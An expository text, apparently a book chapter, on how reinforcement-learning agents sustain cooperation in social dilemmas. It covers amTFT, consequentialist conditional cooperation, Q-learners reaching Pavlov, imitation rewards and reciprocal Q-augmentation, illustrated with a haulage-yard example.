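Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under two assumptions about the game, there is a punishment length for which the partner can do no better than cooperate.

One assumption is that cooperative policies are interchangeable. If two pairs of players each maximise the joint reward, then a player from one pair and a player from the other must also maximise it together. Coins satisfies this well enough, because leaving the other's coins alone works with anyone who does the same. Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, may not. In one trained pair, the first player might clean while the second harvests, and another pair might do the reverse. Combining the first player of one pair with the second player of the other could then leave both cleaning and nobody harvesting. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist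 Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, point out that without this assumption the agents have a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem.

The other assumption, π^D-dominance, is that π^D is the partner's best policy while the agent is punishing it. If this is false, the calculation of *k* could be wrong. For example, if the competitor in the shared yard could send its trucks to another yard until the punishment ended, it would lose less than the 2 points per round the agent expected, and the punishment might be too short to deter it.

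The partner must also be patient enough that it would lose more from permanent mutual defection, starting at the next step, than it could gain from any single action. In the haulage game this means δ > 1/3, as it did for permanent defection against tit-for-tat.

The proof starts from that condition. Each additional punished step adds to the partner's loss, which approaches the loss from permanent punishment as *k* grows. Since the loss from permanent punishment is strictly greater than any single gain, some finite *k* is enough to outweigh the gain. In the table, the haulage agent needs three rounds at δ = 0.35, and this number grows without limit as δ falls towards 1/3.

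Suppose a partner considers defecting once, at any point in the game. It gains at most the largest one-step gain, then faces *k* steps of π^D. Its best reply to π^D is π^D, and *k* is chosen so that it loses more than it gained. If no single defection leaves it better off, no series of them does either, because the partner would do better to drop the last defection in any finite series, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. Discounting makes payoffs in the very distant future too small to change the result. Interchangeability ensures that the partner gets the full cooperative payoff with any cooperative policy, including one it learned separately.

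The theorem applies to exact policies and values, and to a partner that already plays its best reply. Experiments are needed to test whether a learning partner finds that reply, and tournament results come later. Neural networks only approximate π^C and π^D, and the value estimates contain errors. Much of the practical difficulty of amTFT comes from estimating those values.

### Estimating the debit by simulation

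The obvious way to get the debit is to learn the Q-function alongside π^C during training, but this Q-function has to be far more accurate in use than most.

The debit is a small difference between two large numbers. A game of Coins between cooperators is worth about 68 points to each player and a stolen coin about 1, so a 2% error in the value of the game is larger than the theft. Errors that affect both actions equally cancel out, but there is no reason to expect all errors to do so. The training data also contain few examples of a player taking the other's coin, because players in cooperative self-play leave each other's coins alone. The network therefore has to extrapolate in the situations where its accuracy matters most. Small errors accumulate, so an estimate that is too high by 0.02 per step gives an innocent partner a debit of 10 after 500 steps.

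Lerer and Peysakhovich's alternative is rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game from its current position. The agent makes copies of the current state. In half of them the partner takes the action it actually took, and in the other half it takes the cooperative action. Both players then follow π^C for a number of steps in every copy. The agent averages the partner's reward in each half and takes the difference. It doesn't need a network to estimate the value of an unfamiliar action, because the simulator plays out the consequences. The agent also needs rollouts to choose *k*, comparing continued cooperation with a period of mutual defection.

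The method takes a lot of computation: with 50 pairs of rollouts of 20 steps each, judging one action takes 2,000 simulated steps. The agent can skip this when the partner does exactly what π^C suggests, but in a game with many equally good moves the partner will often do something else. The agent also needs a simulator running alongside the real game. A computer game already has one, but the haulage firm would have to build a model of the yard accurate enough to predict the effect of one truck taking one bay.

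Rollouts are also noisy. Coins appear at random, so two simulated games that start with different moves soon differ for reasons unrelated to those moves. A longer rollout captures more of the action's consequences but also more of this noise. If the noise in one debit has a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in the sum of 100 debits has a standard deviation of 5, and even a cooperative partner will eventually cross most thresholds. Quadrupling the number of rollouts only halves the noise. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that games with rare, large payoffs need especially large batches of rollouts.

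When Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues built their own version of amTFT for *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), long rollouts made the debit so variable that their agents detected defections that had not happened. They instead calculated the debit by comparing the immediate rewards of the actual and cooperative actions, and used 20-step rollouts only to choose the length of punishment. They also replaced π^D with a policy that minimises the partner's reward.

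Comparing immediate rewards suits Coins, where a theft benefits the thief at once, but it would work badly where the benefit of defecting comes later. In Clean Up, a player that walks away from the river gains nothing extra until it reaches the orchard and eats apples that grew because others cleaned. By then, it may look the same as a cooperator picking an apple. The full debit would correctly register the loss of future apples, but only if the rollouts were long enough to include them. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Stastny and colleagues used, rewards 20 steps away still have 44% of their weight.

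The simplified version worked in the games it suited, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins, where separately trained agents usually cooperated when they met. This is useful evidence for interchangeability, since owners who train their agents independently cannot match their policies in advance. The same agents did much worse in games with several competing ideas of a fair outcome.

### Shared reward inside the simulator

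The agent that punishes defectors in the real game learned to cooperate by training on team reward, like the agents in the previous section. Here, though, the reward is shared only in the simulator, where the designer controls both copies of the agent, so neither can exploit the other and the program has access to both rewards. In the real game, no payoffs pass between the firms, and each agent's earnings belong to its own owner.

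This arrangement keeps the main advantage of team reward, a single learning problem with a clear goal, and removes its worst weakness, since the agent has another policy to fall back on. It also has team reward's training problems. If one copy turns lazy in the simulator, π^C becomes both a poor plan and a poor standard for judging the real partner. A designer can replace the sum with another welfare function, but still has to define the joint goal.

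Stastny and colleagues note that amTFT also needs the partner's reward function, both during training and in deployment, when the agent calculates the debit. This is easy in Coins, where both players score by the same rules, but in the yard the competitor's cost of waiting is private. If the firm underestimates it, π^C will give the competitor too few bays, and the agent will treat its attempts to get more as defections. Asking the competitor is not much help, because any policy that maximises the joint total will give more bays to a firm that exaggerates its waiting costs. Stastny and colleagues also note that it is difficult to get parties to disclose their preferences honestly.

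### Doing without the partner's rewards

Morri and colleagues set out in 2026 to keep amTFT's switching rule and remove this requirement. Their method, reciprocal Q-augmentation, uses only the agent's own reward. The agent learns its own Q-function and a model that predicts how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. To estimate what an outcome is worth to the partner, it puts itself in the partner's position and uses its own Q-function with the two players' actions swapped:

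cooperative value = own value + α × value with the roles swapped

In the haulage game with α = 1, mutual cooperation scores 3 + 3 = 6, and defecting on a partner expected to cooperate scores 4 + 0 = 4. These are the team rewards, which the agent has rebuilt without seeing its partner's payoffs. Replacing the plus with a minus gives the value for a defecting policy that tries to lower the partner's reward. The agent learns both policies while it plays, so it needs no separate training stage.

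An agent can sensibly put itself in its partner's position only if both players have the same actions and the game works the same way for both, though their payoffs can differ somewhat. Morri and colleagues tested a prisoner's dilemma in which one player had the haulage payoffs and the other had 9, 7, −2 and −4, and pairs of their agents still settled on mutual cooperation. Two haulage firms with similar trucks would probably meet these conditions, but a haulage firm and the yard's owner would not.

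Their switching rule also uses a different score. At each step, the agent takes the value it would have expected for itself if the partner had followed the agent's own cooperative policy, subtracts the value to itself of what the partner actually did, and adds the difference to the score. If it expected 3 and got 0 in a single round of the haulage game, the score rises by 3. The score can never fall below zero, so a partner can't use earlier good behaviour to offset later defections. When the score passes a threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for K steps, then resets the score and starts cooperating again.

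This counts the agent's loss where amTFT counts the partner's gain. The agent now punishes the truck that blocks the gate for no benefit, but it also punishes a partner that is only incompetent. The designer also sets K by hand, whereas amTFT estimates how long punishment must last to outweigh the partner's gain, and the theorem depends on that. A fixed K has no such guarantee, and whether it deters a given partner depends on how well the designer has tuned it.

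Both methods require the agent to see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe amTFT as complex or impossible to use in games where players can't see everything that happens. In the haulage yard, each firm may see which bays are full but not whether the trucks in them still have anything to unload.

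## Judging a partner by one's own results: consequentialist conditional cooperation

A haulage firm that can't tell whether a rival's parked truck is still unloading can count how often its own trucks get a bay. Peysakhovich and Lerer's strategy, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), relies on this kind of evidence. They first posted the work in October 2017 and revised it in March 2018. Like an amTFT agent, a CCC agent switches between π^C and π^D, but it chooses based on its own reward so far. It cooperates if it has earned roughly what it would expect with a cooperative partner, and defects if it has earned much less.

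During the game, the agent doesn't need to know what its partner did or earned. This helps when the partner's actions are hidden, or when they are visible but their effects are too hard to predict for amTFT to value them.

Economists had already studied a similar strategy for cartels. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models firms that agree to limit output but face uncertain demand. When the market price is low, a firm cannot tell whether demand has fallen or a rival is secretly overproducing, so the firms respond to any unexpectedly low price with a temporary price war. These wars break out even if nobody cheats, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports a 2021 finding that Q-learning programs can sustain collusion when they monitor each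 other imperfectly, using strategies much like Green and Porter's.

### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in a game called Fishery. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Each side is a five-by-five grid, and neither agent can see the other's side. Young fish appear at random on both sides and swim across, maturing on the way. An agent catches a fish by walking over it, and earns 1 for a young fish and 3 for a mature one. A cooperator leaves the young fish to cross to its partner and eats only the mature ones that arrive from the other side, while a defector eats both.

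Suppose one fish appears on each side and none gets away. Two cooperators each catch a mature fish and earn 3, while two defectors each catch a young fish and earn 1. A defector facing a cooperator catches a young fish and a mature one and earns 4, and the cooperator gets nothing. These payoffs match the haulage table, but here an agent whose mature fish fail to arrive doesn't know whether its partner caught them young or few fish appeared.

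### The rule

The agent keeps track of its average reward per step since the game began. It plays π^C while that average is above a threshold T, and π^D otherwise. The threshold is:

T = (1 − α) ρ_CC + α ρ_CD

Here ρ_CC is the agent's long-run average reward when both players follow π^C, and ρ_CD is its average when it follows π^C and its partner follows π^D. The designer chooses the leniency α between 0 and 1. A small α puts the threshold just below ρ_CC, which makes the agent strict, and a larger α makes the agent more tolerant.

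In the haulage game, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so with α = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. The table shows what happens when an agent starts by cooperating and its partner defects once, then cooperates.

| Round | Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Agent's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 2.67 |
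| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 2.75 |

The agent cooperates again after two rounds, because the partner's cooperation has lifted the agent's average to 2.67. The partner earned 4 points over the first three rounds, but would have earned 9 by cooperating throughout. If the partner had kept defecting, the agent would have earned 1 point in every later round, and the agent's average would never have reached 2.4.

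When an amTFT agent starts punishing its partner, it calculates how long the punishment will last. A CCC agent's punishment has no set length, and the partner can end it sooner by giving the agent extra reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize."

### The two guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the rule works in the long run if the game is reward-ergodic, meaning that for any pair of policies, each player's average reward settles at a fixed rate that does not depend on the starting state. Fishery is reward-ergodic because new fish keep arriving, so a bad start matters less and less. A haulage contract might not be. If one missed delivery could lose the firm its largest customer for good, the firm's later average reward would depend on whether that had happened, and ρ_CC would no longer be a reliable benchmark.

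CCC can be adapted to some games that fail this test. If an unknown but lasting condition, such as a weak economy, scales both players' rewards by the same factor, the agent can compare its reward with its partner's instead of with a fixed threshold. The agent must then observe its partner's reward, which CCC otherwise doesn't require.

The theorem also assumes that cooperative policies are interchangeable, as the amTFT theorem does. The two defecting policies must be best replies to each other and pay both players less than cooperation. Finally, an agent that sometimes plays π^D against a steady cooperator must earn at least as much as one that always cooperates. Under these conditions, the agent has two guarantees:

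- **Cooperation Wins.** If the partner follows π^C, both players' average rewards approach the rate for full cooperation.
- **Defecting Doesn't Pay.** If the partner behaves in a way that leaves the agent with less than T in the long run, the partner's own average ends up no higher than the rate for mutual defection.

The proof of the first guarantee compares the agent's total reward with what it would have if it had earned exactly T at every step. With a cooperative partner, the agent averages at least ρ_CC whether it is cooperating or punishing, so its surplus over that total grows on average, by at least 0.6 per round in the haulage game. Bad luck can still shrink the surplus, but ergodicity makes a large drop unlikely after enough steps, and because rewards are bounded, the agent can lose only a limited amount before then. Once the surplus exceeds that amount, the agent will very probably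 never fall below the threshold again. It therefore punishes a cooperator for only a finite number of steps, which do not affect the long-run average.

The second guarantee is easier to prove. If the agent's average settles below T, it eventually plays π^D at every step. The partner's best reply to π^D is its own π^D, so the partner cannot average more than what it would get from mutual defection.

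The assumption about occasional defection can fail when cooperation takes several steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a room where an agent cooperates by walking to the left side and defects by walking to the right. An agent that keeps switching may end up in the middle and earn nothing. They suggest two thresholds, a lower one for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation, so the agent follows each policy long enough to benefit from it.

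### Two CCC agents after a mistake

The first guarantee applies to a partner that always follows π^C, but another CCC agent does not always do so, because it also punishes. Suppose two CCC agents play the haulage game with α = 0.2, and one defects by mistake in round 1. It earns 4 and the other earns 0. In round 2 the other agent punishes, so the rewards are reversed and each agent averages 2. Both are now below 2.4, so both defect and earn 1 per round from then on, which keeps their averages below 2.4.

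A mistake in round 2 has the same result. By round 3, each agent has earned enough that a single punishment brings both averages back above the threshold, and from round 6 onwards the agents don't react to a single mistake. The danger therefore comes at the start of the game, when the average covers few rounds. A designer could reduce it by making the agent cooperate for an opening period whatever happens, but a defector could exploit the agent during that period.

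### What a partner can take without being punished

The leniency that protects the agent from false alarms also lets a partner defect some of the time. For example, a partner could repeatedly cooperate for five rounds and defect in the sixth. After six rounds the agent has 15 points, an average of 2.5, so it keeps cooperating. The partner earns 19 points every six rounds, or 3.17 per round instead of the 3 it would earn by always cooperating.

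More generally, if the partner defects in a share *f* of the rounds and the agent keeps cooperating, the agent averages 3(1 − *f*) and the partner averages 3 + *f*. The agent's average stays above its threshold of 2.4 as long as *f* is below 0.2. A partner that defects slightly less than 20% of the time therefore averages nearly 3.2, while the agent's average falls from 3 to just over 2.4. No pattern of play earns the partner more than 3.2 in the long run without pushing the agent below its threshold.

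Peysakhovich and Lerer do not report this calculation, but it follows from their rule. It is consistent with their second guarantee, which covers only partners that leave the agent with less than T. The calculation implies that a patient, selfish partner's best reply to a CCC agent is to cooperate most of the time and cheat up to the limit. The agent's owner loses three points for every point the partner gains by cheating. With α = 0.05, the partner could average at most 3.05, so a strict threshold nearly removes the problem in a game without random rewards.

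The partner can also defect many times in a row. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent has 300 points, and 24 consecutive defections would leave its average at 2.42, still above the threshold. After 1,000 rounds, the partner could defect 249 times in a row. An amTFT agent with a debit threshold of 2 would punish the third defection in either case. The CCC agent reacts more slowly as the game goes on because each new reward has less effect on the average. Averaging only recent rewards would make it react faster, but bad luck would then trigger more punishments, and the proof would no longer apply as it stands.

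### Thresholds for games of limited length

Long-run averages are of little help in a game that lasts 1,000 steps. A cooperative partner may have learned a slightly different π^C, the starting positions may favour one side, and the rewards are random. An agent that applied the long-run threshold from the first step would often punish a cooperator when its own early rewards were low.

Peysakhovich and Lerer's practical version sets a new threshold at every step by simulating other games alongside the real one. The agent runs 32 games in which both players follow π^C, and another 32 in which it follows π^C and its partner follows π^D. It advances each simulated game by one step for every step of the real one, and records its total reward in each. The threshold at step *t* is:

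T_t = (1 − α) × (the *q*-quantile of its totals with a cooperator) + α × (its average total with a defector)

The *q*-quantile is the total that a fraction *q* of the games fall below. With *q* = 0.1 and 32 games, it is roughly the third- or fourth-worst total. If the quantile were 20 points at some step, and the average total with a defector were 6, then with α = 0.05 the threshold would be 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 6 = 19.3. The agent cooperates if its total in the real game is at least the threshold.

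Because the threshold is based on a low quantile instead of the average, the agent tolerates the runs of bad luck it would sometimes have with a genuine cooperator. Lowering *q* or raising α reduces false alarms, but the agent then takes longer to notice defectors. In Fishery, with *q* = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the agent's total mostly stayed above the threshold with a cooperator and mostly dropped below it early with a defector.

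The simulations take 64 steps for each step of the real game, far fewer than amTFT's rollouts can take to judge a single action. The designer can also calculate the thresholds once before the game, for the longest game of interest, and give the agent the list. In that case only training requires a simulator.

A threshold at the 10% quantile can produce false alarms in more than 10% of games, because the agent checks its total at every step and each check gives a cooperator another chance to fall below the line through bad luck. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a statistical problem. In its setting, players agree to choose their actions with certain probabilities but can observe only the resulting actions. Each player tests whether the others' actions fit the agreement, and punishes permanently if the test finds that they don't.

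Capitaine and colleagues offer two tests. Their "anytime" test stays valid however often the players check, so the chance of ever punishing an innocent partner remains below a limit set in advance. If a partner deviates in the same way every round, the test detects it in finite expected time, but it does not cover partners that vary their behaviour. Their batch test divides the game into blocks and checks each one separately. It deters any pattern of deviation but sets no such limit on the chance of a false punishment over the whole game. Both tests use the partner's actions, so an agent in Fishery, whose only evidence is its own catch, could not apply them directly. A false alarm also does less harm in Fishery, because a CCC agent can return to cooperation.

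### Results in Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents on individual reward and 50 pairs on team reward. They then drew policies at random from these pools to play 1,000-step games against partners the policies had not trained with. The table gives each strategy's average payoff in three comparisons.

| Strategy | Payoff when both players use it | Payoff against a defector, compared with defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
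|---|---|---|---|
| π^C | 141 | −36 | −31 |
| π^D | 64 | 0 | −34 |
| CCC | 125 | −3 | 64 |

The learned policies again form a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 141 each and two defectors earn 64 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns about 172 and the cooperator about 28. Against a defector, a CCC agent earns only 3 points less than it would by defecting from the start, whereas a pure cooperator earns 36 less. A partner earns 64 points more by cooperating with a CCC agent than by defecting against it, but earns 31 more by defecting against a pure cooperator than by cooperating.

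Two CCC agents earned 16 points less than two pure cooperators. False alarms probably account for at least part of that gap, because when one agent punishes, it lowers the other's total and can set off punishment in return. The gap is small compared with the 77 points that separate mutual cooperation from mutual defection.

The tournament did not test CCC against a partner that cheats just within its threshold, because the partners in these comparisons were consistent cooperators, consistent defectors and other CCC agents. It also did not test the effect of inaccurate simulations, because the simulated games matched the real one exactly. A haulage firm that overestimated how many bays a cooperative rival would free up would set its threshold too high and punish a cooperator.

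### Outcomes and intentions

A CCC agent can blame its partner for bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate this with a game in which one person, the dictator, divides money with a partner by rolling one of two dice. The fair die usually gives an even split and the unfair die usually does not, but either can produce either result. If the dictator rolls the fair die and gets an uneven split, a consequentialist counts that as a defection. An agent that judges intentions looks at which die the dictator chose. amTFT judges intentions by calculating the expected effect of an action.

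The game comes from *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009). In their version, the first player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll, which favoured a selfish, a fair and a generous split. A second player could then add up to $9 to the first player's payoff or take up to $9 away, at no cost. Of the 30 second players, 11 based their response only on the outcome, 14 considered both the outcome and the choice of die, and nobody considered only the die. The other five gave the maximum reward in every case. A selfish outcome lowered the average response by $4.29 compared with a fair one, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47.

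People judge differently when they decide whether to keep a partner. In *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015), the partner chose between two dice, one with a two-thirds chance of an even split and the other with a one-third chance. When participants could add or subtract money, 14 of 31 responded to the choice of die and 14 to the outcome. When they could instead stay with the partner or switch to a new one, 24 of 31 responded to the die and only 8 to the outcome. Martin and Cushman suggest that intentions predict a partner's future behaviour better than outcomes do, while punishing a bad outcome may teach the partner to avoid it.

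These findings don't show that judging by outcomes is a good design for software. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that people rely on outcomes more than is optimal. With Martin and Cushman's dice, an observer who sees the die knows the partner's choice at once. Suppose another observer sees only the splits, and calls the partner fair if more than half of them were even. If the partner always uses the same die, that observer is wrong a third of the time after one roll, 14% after nine rolls and 4% after 25. Outcomes eventually reveal a steady intention, but slowly. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents for social dilemmas will need to combine both kinds of evidence.

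### Slow games and hostile partners

The time a CCC agent takes to spot a defector depends on how random its rewards are and on the game's mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the game's starting state to stop mattering. In Fishery, a partner that starts eating young fish does not reduce the agent's catch until the fish already crossing have arrived. If a rival's trucks could create a backlog that took weeks to clear, the haulage firm might get poor results for weeks after the rival started cooperating, and would keep punishing it.

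Rare, large losses make detection even slower. Suppose each defection by a rival has a 10% chance of losing the firm 30 points, instead of always losing it 3. The expected loss is the same, but there is a 35% chance that ten defections in a row cause no loss for the agent to notice. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that defectors could exploit CCC agents over 1,000 steps in a version of Pong with this kind of risk, while amTFT agents did better against them.

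Clifton and Riché's 2020 draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, later made the role of mixing time explicit in a related method. The method's agents punish in blocks of limited length. Each block has to last long enough for the agent to learn how to punish, and for the punished player's average reward to settle near its long-run value. The blocks are therefore long in a slowly mixing game, and a mistaken punishment does more harm.

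CCC also has no general guarantee against a partner that wants to destroy value. If a rival parks a truck across the gate at its own expense, the CCC agent, unlike an amTFT agent, will notice the loss. But it can only switch to π^D, which it learned against a selfish copy of itself. Against a selfish partner that plays its best reply, π^D secures at least the mutual defection payoff in the long run. A rival willing to lose money to block the gate can push the firm below that level, and the agent has no other policy to switch to.

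## Learning to reciprocate while playing

amTFT and CCC agents finish learning before the real game, and then a hand-written rule switches them between two fixed policies. Eccles and colleagues argued in 2019 that agents should learn to reciprocate instead. Cooperation often comes in degrees, as when a haulage firm releases some of its spare bays but not all, and an agent with only two policies can't match a partner that does this. Learning during play also avoids the need for a simulator.

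### What selfish learners do on their own

A small test by Lerer and Peysakhovich suggested that agents trained on individual reward don't learn to reciprocate without a special method, even though the set-up favoured cooperation. The agents learned by policy gradient, which makes a move more likely when the rewards that follow it are better than usual. Each agent had to learn only its probability of cooperating after each of the four combinations of last round's moves. Those four probabilities can represent tit-for-tat and two other strategies that sustain cooperation. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects if they made different ones. Lerer and Peysakhovich add that people do learn to cooperate in experiments with similar payoffs and game lengths.

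Suppose both agents in the haulage example start by cooperating half the time, whatever happened in the last round. Since neither reacts to the other, defecting earns exactly 1 more in the current round and loses nothing later, so both agents learn to defect more often. Either agent could change this by reliably punishing defection, but its learning rule treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, so its updates don't account for the benefit of changing that behaviour.

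Evolutionary models often give a more hopeful result, because they have a population of players instead of one pair. Take a 20-round game in which nearly everyone always defects. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player earns 19 and another defector earns 20. Against a tit-for-tat player, another tit-for-tat player earns 60 and a defector earns 23. If players meet at random, tit-for-tat does better on average once it makes up more than 1 in 38 of the population. This argument doesn't help a learner with a single partner, because it has no chance of meeting another reciprocator. However, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which players copied successful strategies and most populations moved to unconditional defection, although tit-for-tat sometimes allowed a more generous version of itself to spread. When mutation kept introducing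 new strategies, the population cycled between cooperation and defection.

### Q-learners that reach Pavlov

Selfish learners can find cooperation under the right conditions. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved this for Q-learning agents that remember the last round. Their agent plays against a copy of itself, and both copies read from and update the same table of Q-values. It starts by always defecting and passes through three stages:

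| Stage | After mutual defection | After mutual cooperation | Rewards per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defects | Defects | 1, 1, 1, 1 … |
| Lose-shift | Cooperates | Defects | 3, 1, 3, 1 … |
| Pavlov | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3, 3, 3 … |

The change comes from the starting Q-values. With the haulage payoffs and δ = 0.9, suppose the starting values after mutual defection are 20 for defecting and 15 for cooperating. Both copies defect and earn 1 per round, so the estimate for defecting falls towards its true value of 10. When it drops below 15, both copies cooperate. Suppose also that the starting values after mutual cooperation are 26 for defecting and 25 for cooperating. Both copies then defect again, but alternating between payoffs of 1 and 3 is worth only about 19.5 from that point, so the estimate of 26 soon falls below 25. From then on, both cooperate every round,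 and the value of doing so rises towards 30.

The agent escapes from mutual defection because its optimistic initial estimate for cooperating leads it to try cooperating. If the table had valued cooperation after mutual defection at 8 instead of 15, defecting would always have had the higher estimate. The discount factor must also exceed 1/2 for Pavlov to be stable with these payoffs. This is the same threshold as for a one-round punishment by amTFT, because a pair of Pavlov players also returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

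Sharing a table matters as much as optimism. If two copies follow the same table and their last moves matched, their next moves will match too. They therefore compare the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection, and almost never get the 4 from defecting alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents chose their moves at random according to their learned probabilities, so they kept getting the 4 from defecting alone and the 0 from cooperating alone, which make defection attractive.

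Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to agents that occasionally explore by making a random move. If the exploration rate and learning rate are small enough, the agents reach a cooperative policy with high probability. However, the theorem's cooperative policies include lose-shift, which cooperates only every other round. In simulations with δ = 0.6, no run reached cooperation when agents explored 20% of the time. A neural-network version reached Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps when the researchers first trained it against a random player and then gradually reduced exploration.

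Bertrand and colleagues assume that both agents share a Q-table, which two haulage firms would not normally do. They call this assumption the main limitation of their analysis, though they cite simulations in which separate Q-learners still played Pavlov most of the time. They also cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only if several competitors used it. That is consistent with learned cooperation among sellers, which customers would call collusion, but higher margins do not show that the programs reward and punish each other. A firm can set the starting values and exploration rate of its own agent but not its rival's, so it has reason to build reciprocity into the agent it controls.

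### A reward for matching the partner's niceness

Eccles and colleagues gave their agent an additional reward for treating its partner as its partner treats it. They called this agent an imitator and its partner, an ordinary selfish learner, an innovator. The imitator's extra reward is:

extra reward = −(N_agent − N_partner)²

N is a player's recent niceness. The extra reward is zero when the two players have been equally nice and becomes more negative as they move apart. Niceness adds up the effects of a player's actions, with older actions counting less:

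N = n(now) + γ · n(one step ago) + γ² · n(two steps ago) + …

A neural network estimates the niceness *n* of a single action. It learns to predict the imitator's own future reward from the partner's situation, V(s), and from that situation together with the action the partner takes there, Q(s, a). The difference is the niceness of the action:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A partner's action is nice if it raises the imitator's expected reward and nasty if it lowers it. The imitator can learn this from only its own rewards and the partner's states and actions, without seeing the partner's payoffs. In 100 games of Coins, the trained network scored a partner's theft of the imitator's coin at −0.35 on average and the partner's other moves at almost zero. It also gave low scores to the partner's steps towards such a coin.

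The factor γ determines how long a past defection affects the agent's behavior. In the haulage game, a partner's cooperation is always worth 3 more to the agent than its defection. If the partner defects once while the agent cooperates, their niceness scores end up 3 apart. If both cooperate in the next round, the gap shrinks to 3γ. If the partner cooperates but the agent retaliates, the gap becomes 3 − 3γ in the other direction. Retaliating therefore gives a smaller penalty than forgiving when γ is above 1/2, and a larger one when γ is below 1/2. If the partner instead defects a second time, defecting too leaves a smaller gap than cooperating, whatever the value of γ.

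#### When an agent can judge itself by its partner's standard

The network learns only from the partner's actions, but calculating the extra reward also requires a score for the agent's own actions. The imitator gets this score by feeding its own actions into the network as if the partner had taken them. This makes sense only if both players have the same possible states and actions, see the same things in a given state, and earn rewards in the same way. In Coins, the researchers had to swap the coin colours in one player's view, because taking a red coin is theft for one player and a fair pick-up for the other.

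The network also gives unreliable scores to actions that the partner rarely or never takes. Eccles and colleagues therefore penalised the imitator for choosing such actions, which keeps its behaviour close to the behaviour the network was trained on. The penalty made results more consistent across runs of Clean Up, but it did not increase cooperation by itself, because copying a partner's habits doesn't reward or punish the partner.

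Cooperation in Coins rose well above the level of selfish agents but fell short of amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. A version that replaced the network with a hand-written count of thefts also fell short. Eccles and colleagues rebuilt the game, so they did not compare the scores directly. They suggest that amTFT gives a learning partner clearer feedback because it switches sharply between two well-defined policies, whereas an imitator adjusts gradually. The imitation design applies more widely, though, and also raised cooperation in five-player games.

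#### The cost to the owner

The imitator trains on its own payoff plus the extra reward for matching, which the designer scales by a weight *c* and divides by its average size to keep it in proportion. An agent trained this way sometimes gives up payoff to match its partner. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting every round would earn the agent's owner 4 per round and cooperating would earn 3, but a strong enough matching reward teaches the agent to cooperate. If a rival truck blocks the gate at a loss to its own firm, the imitator has an incentive to cause similar harm in return, even if that costs its owner money too.

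These sacrifices can be worthwhile if they persuade the partner to cooperate, just as carrying out a threat can be. But an owner who wants the agent to maximise profit has to trust that any profit lost because of the extra reward will be recovered, and the training signal doesn't measure whether it is. amTFT, by contrast, changes the reward only in the simulator.

### Predicting how the partner will respond

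Morri and colleagues' reciprocal Q-augmentation changes how the agent values its actions without changing its reward. The agent estimates the partner's interests by applying its own Q-function with the roles swapped, as described for amTFT. To do this, it must predict what the partner will do, which depends on what the agent itself does. Game theorists call such a prediction a conjecture.

The opponent model has three parts. The first keeps a running summary of the states and both players' actions. The second turns the summary into a small set of numbers describing the partner's current behaviour, with some randomness to represent uncertainty. The third takes those numbers, the current state and an action the agent is considering, and returns a probability for each of the partner's possible responses. Training improves the predictions and penalises sudden changes in the numbers, so one unusual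 move doesn't greatly change the agent's estimate of its partner's behaviour.

The agent then builds two value functions from one Q-function, which differ only in a sign:

cooperative: Q(own action, partner's action) + α · Q(predicted response, own action)

defecting: Q(own action, partner's action) − α · Q(predicted response, own action)

With α = 1 and perfect predictions, the haulage payoffs become:

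| Agent's move, partner's move | Cooperative version | Defecting version |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The cooperative values are the usual team rewards. The defecting version turns the dilemma into pure conflict, where harming the partner is as good as earning a point. An agent can learn harsher punishment from this than from individual reward. In CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Clean Up where players can temporarily freeze each other, the punishing policy relied heavily on freezing.

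The running score that triggers punishment is a cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. The test uses the cooperative value function, but the role-swapped term does not depend on what the partner did, so it cancels out and leaves only the agent's own loss.

The swap works only if both players have the same actions and rules and rank the outcomes in the same order. Morri and colleagues state that the agent needs no access to the partner's policy, but their formula for training the agent's policy averages over the partner's action probabilities. An agent facing a stranger would have to use its own predictions of those probabilities instead. So far the method covers only two players. Its cooperative agents earned more in total than agents trained with QMIX, and an agent that switched policies got a selfish learner to cooperate in repeated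 matrix games.

### Influencing how the partner learns

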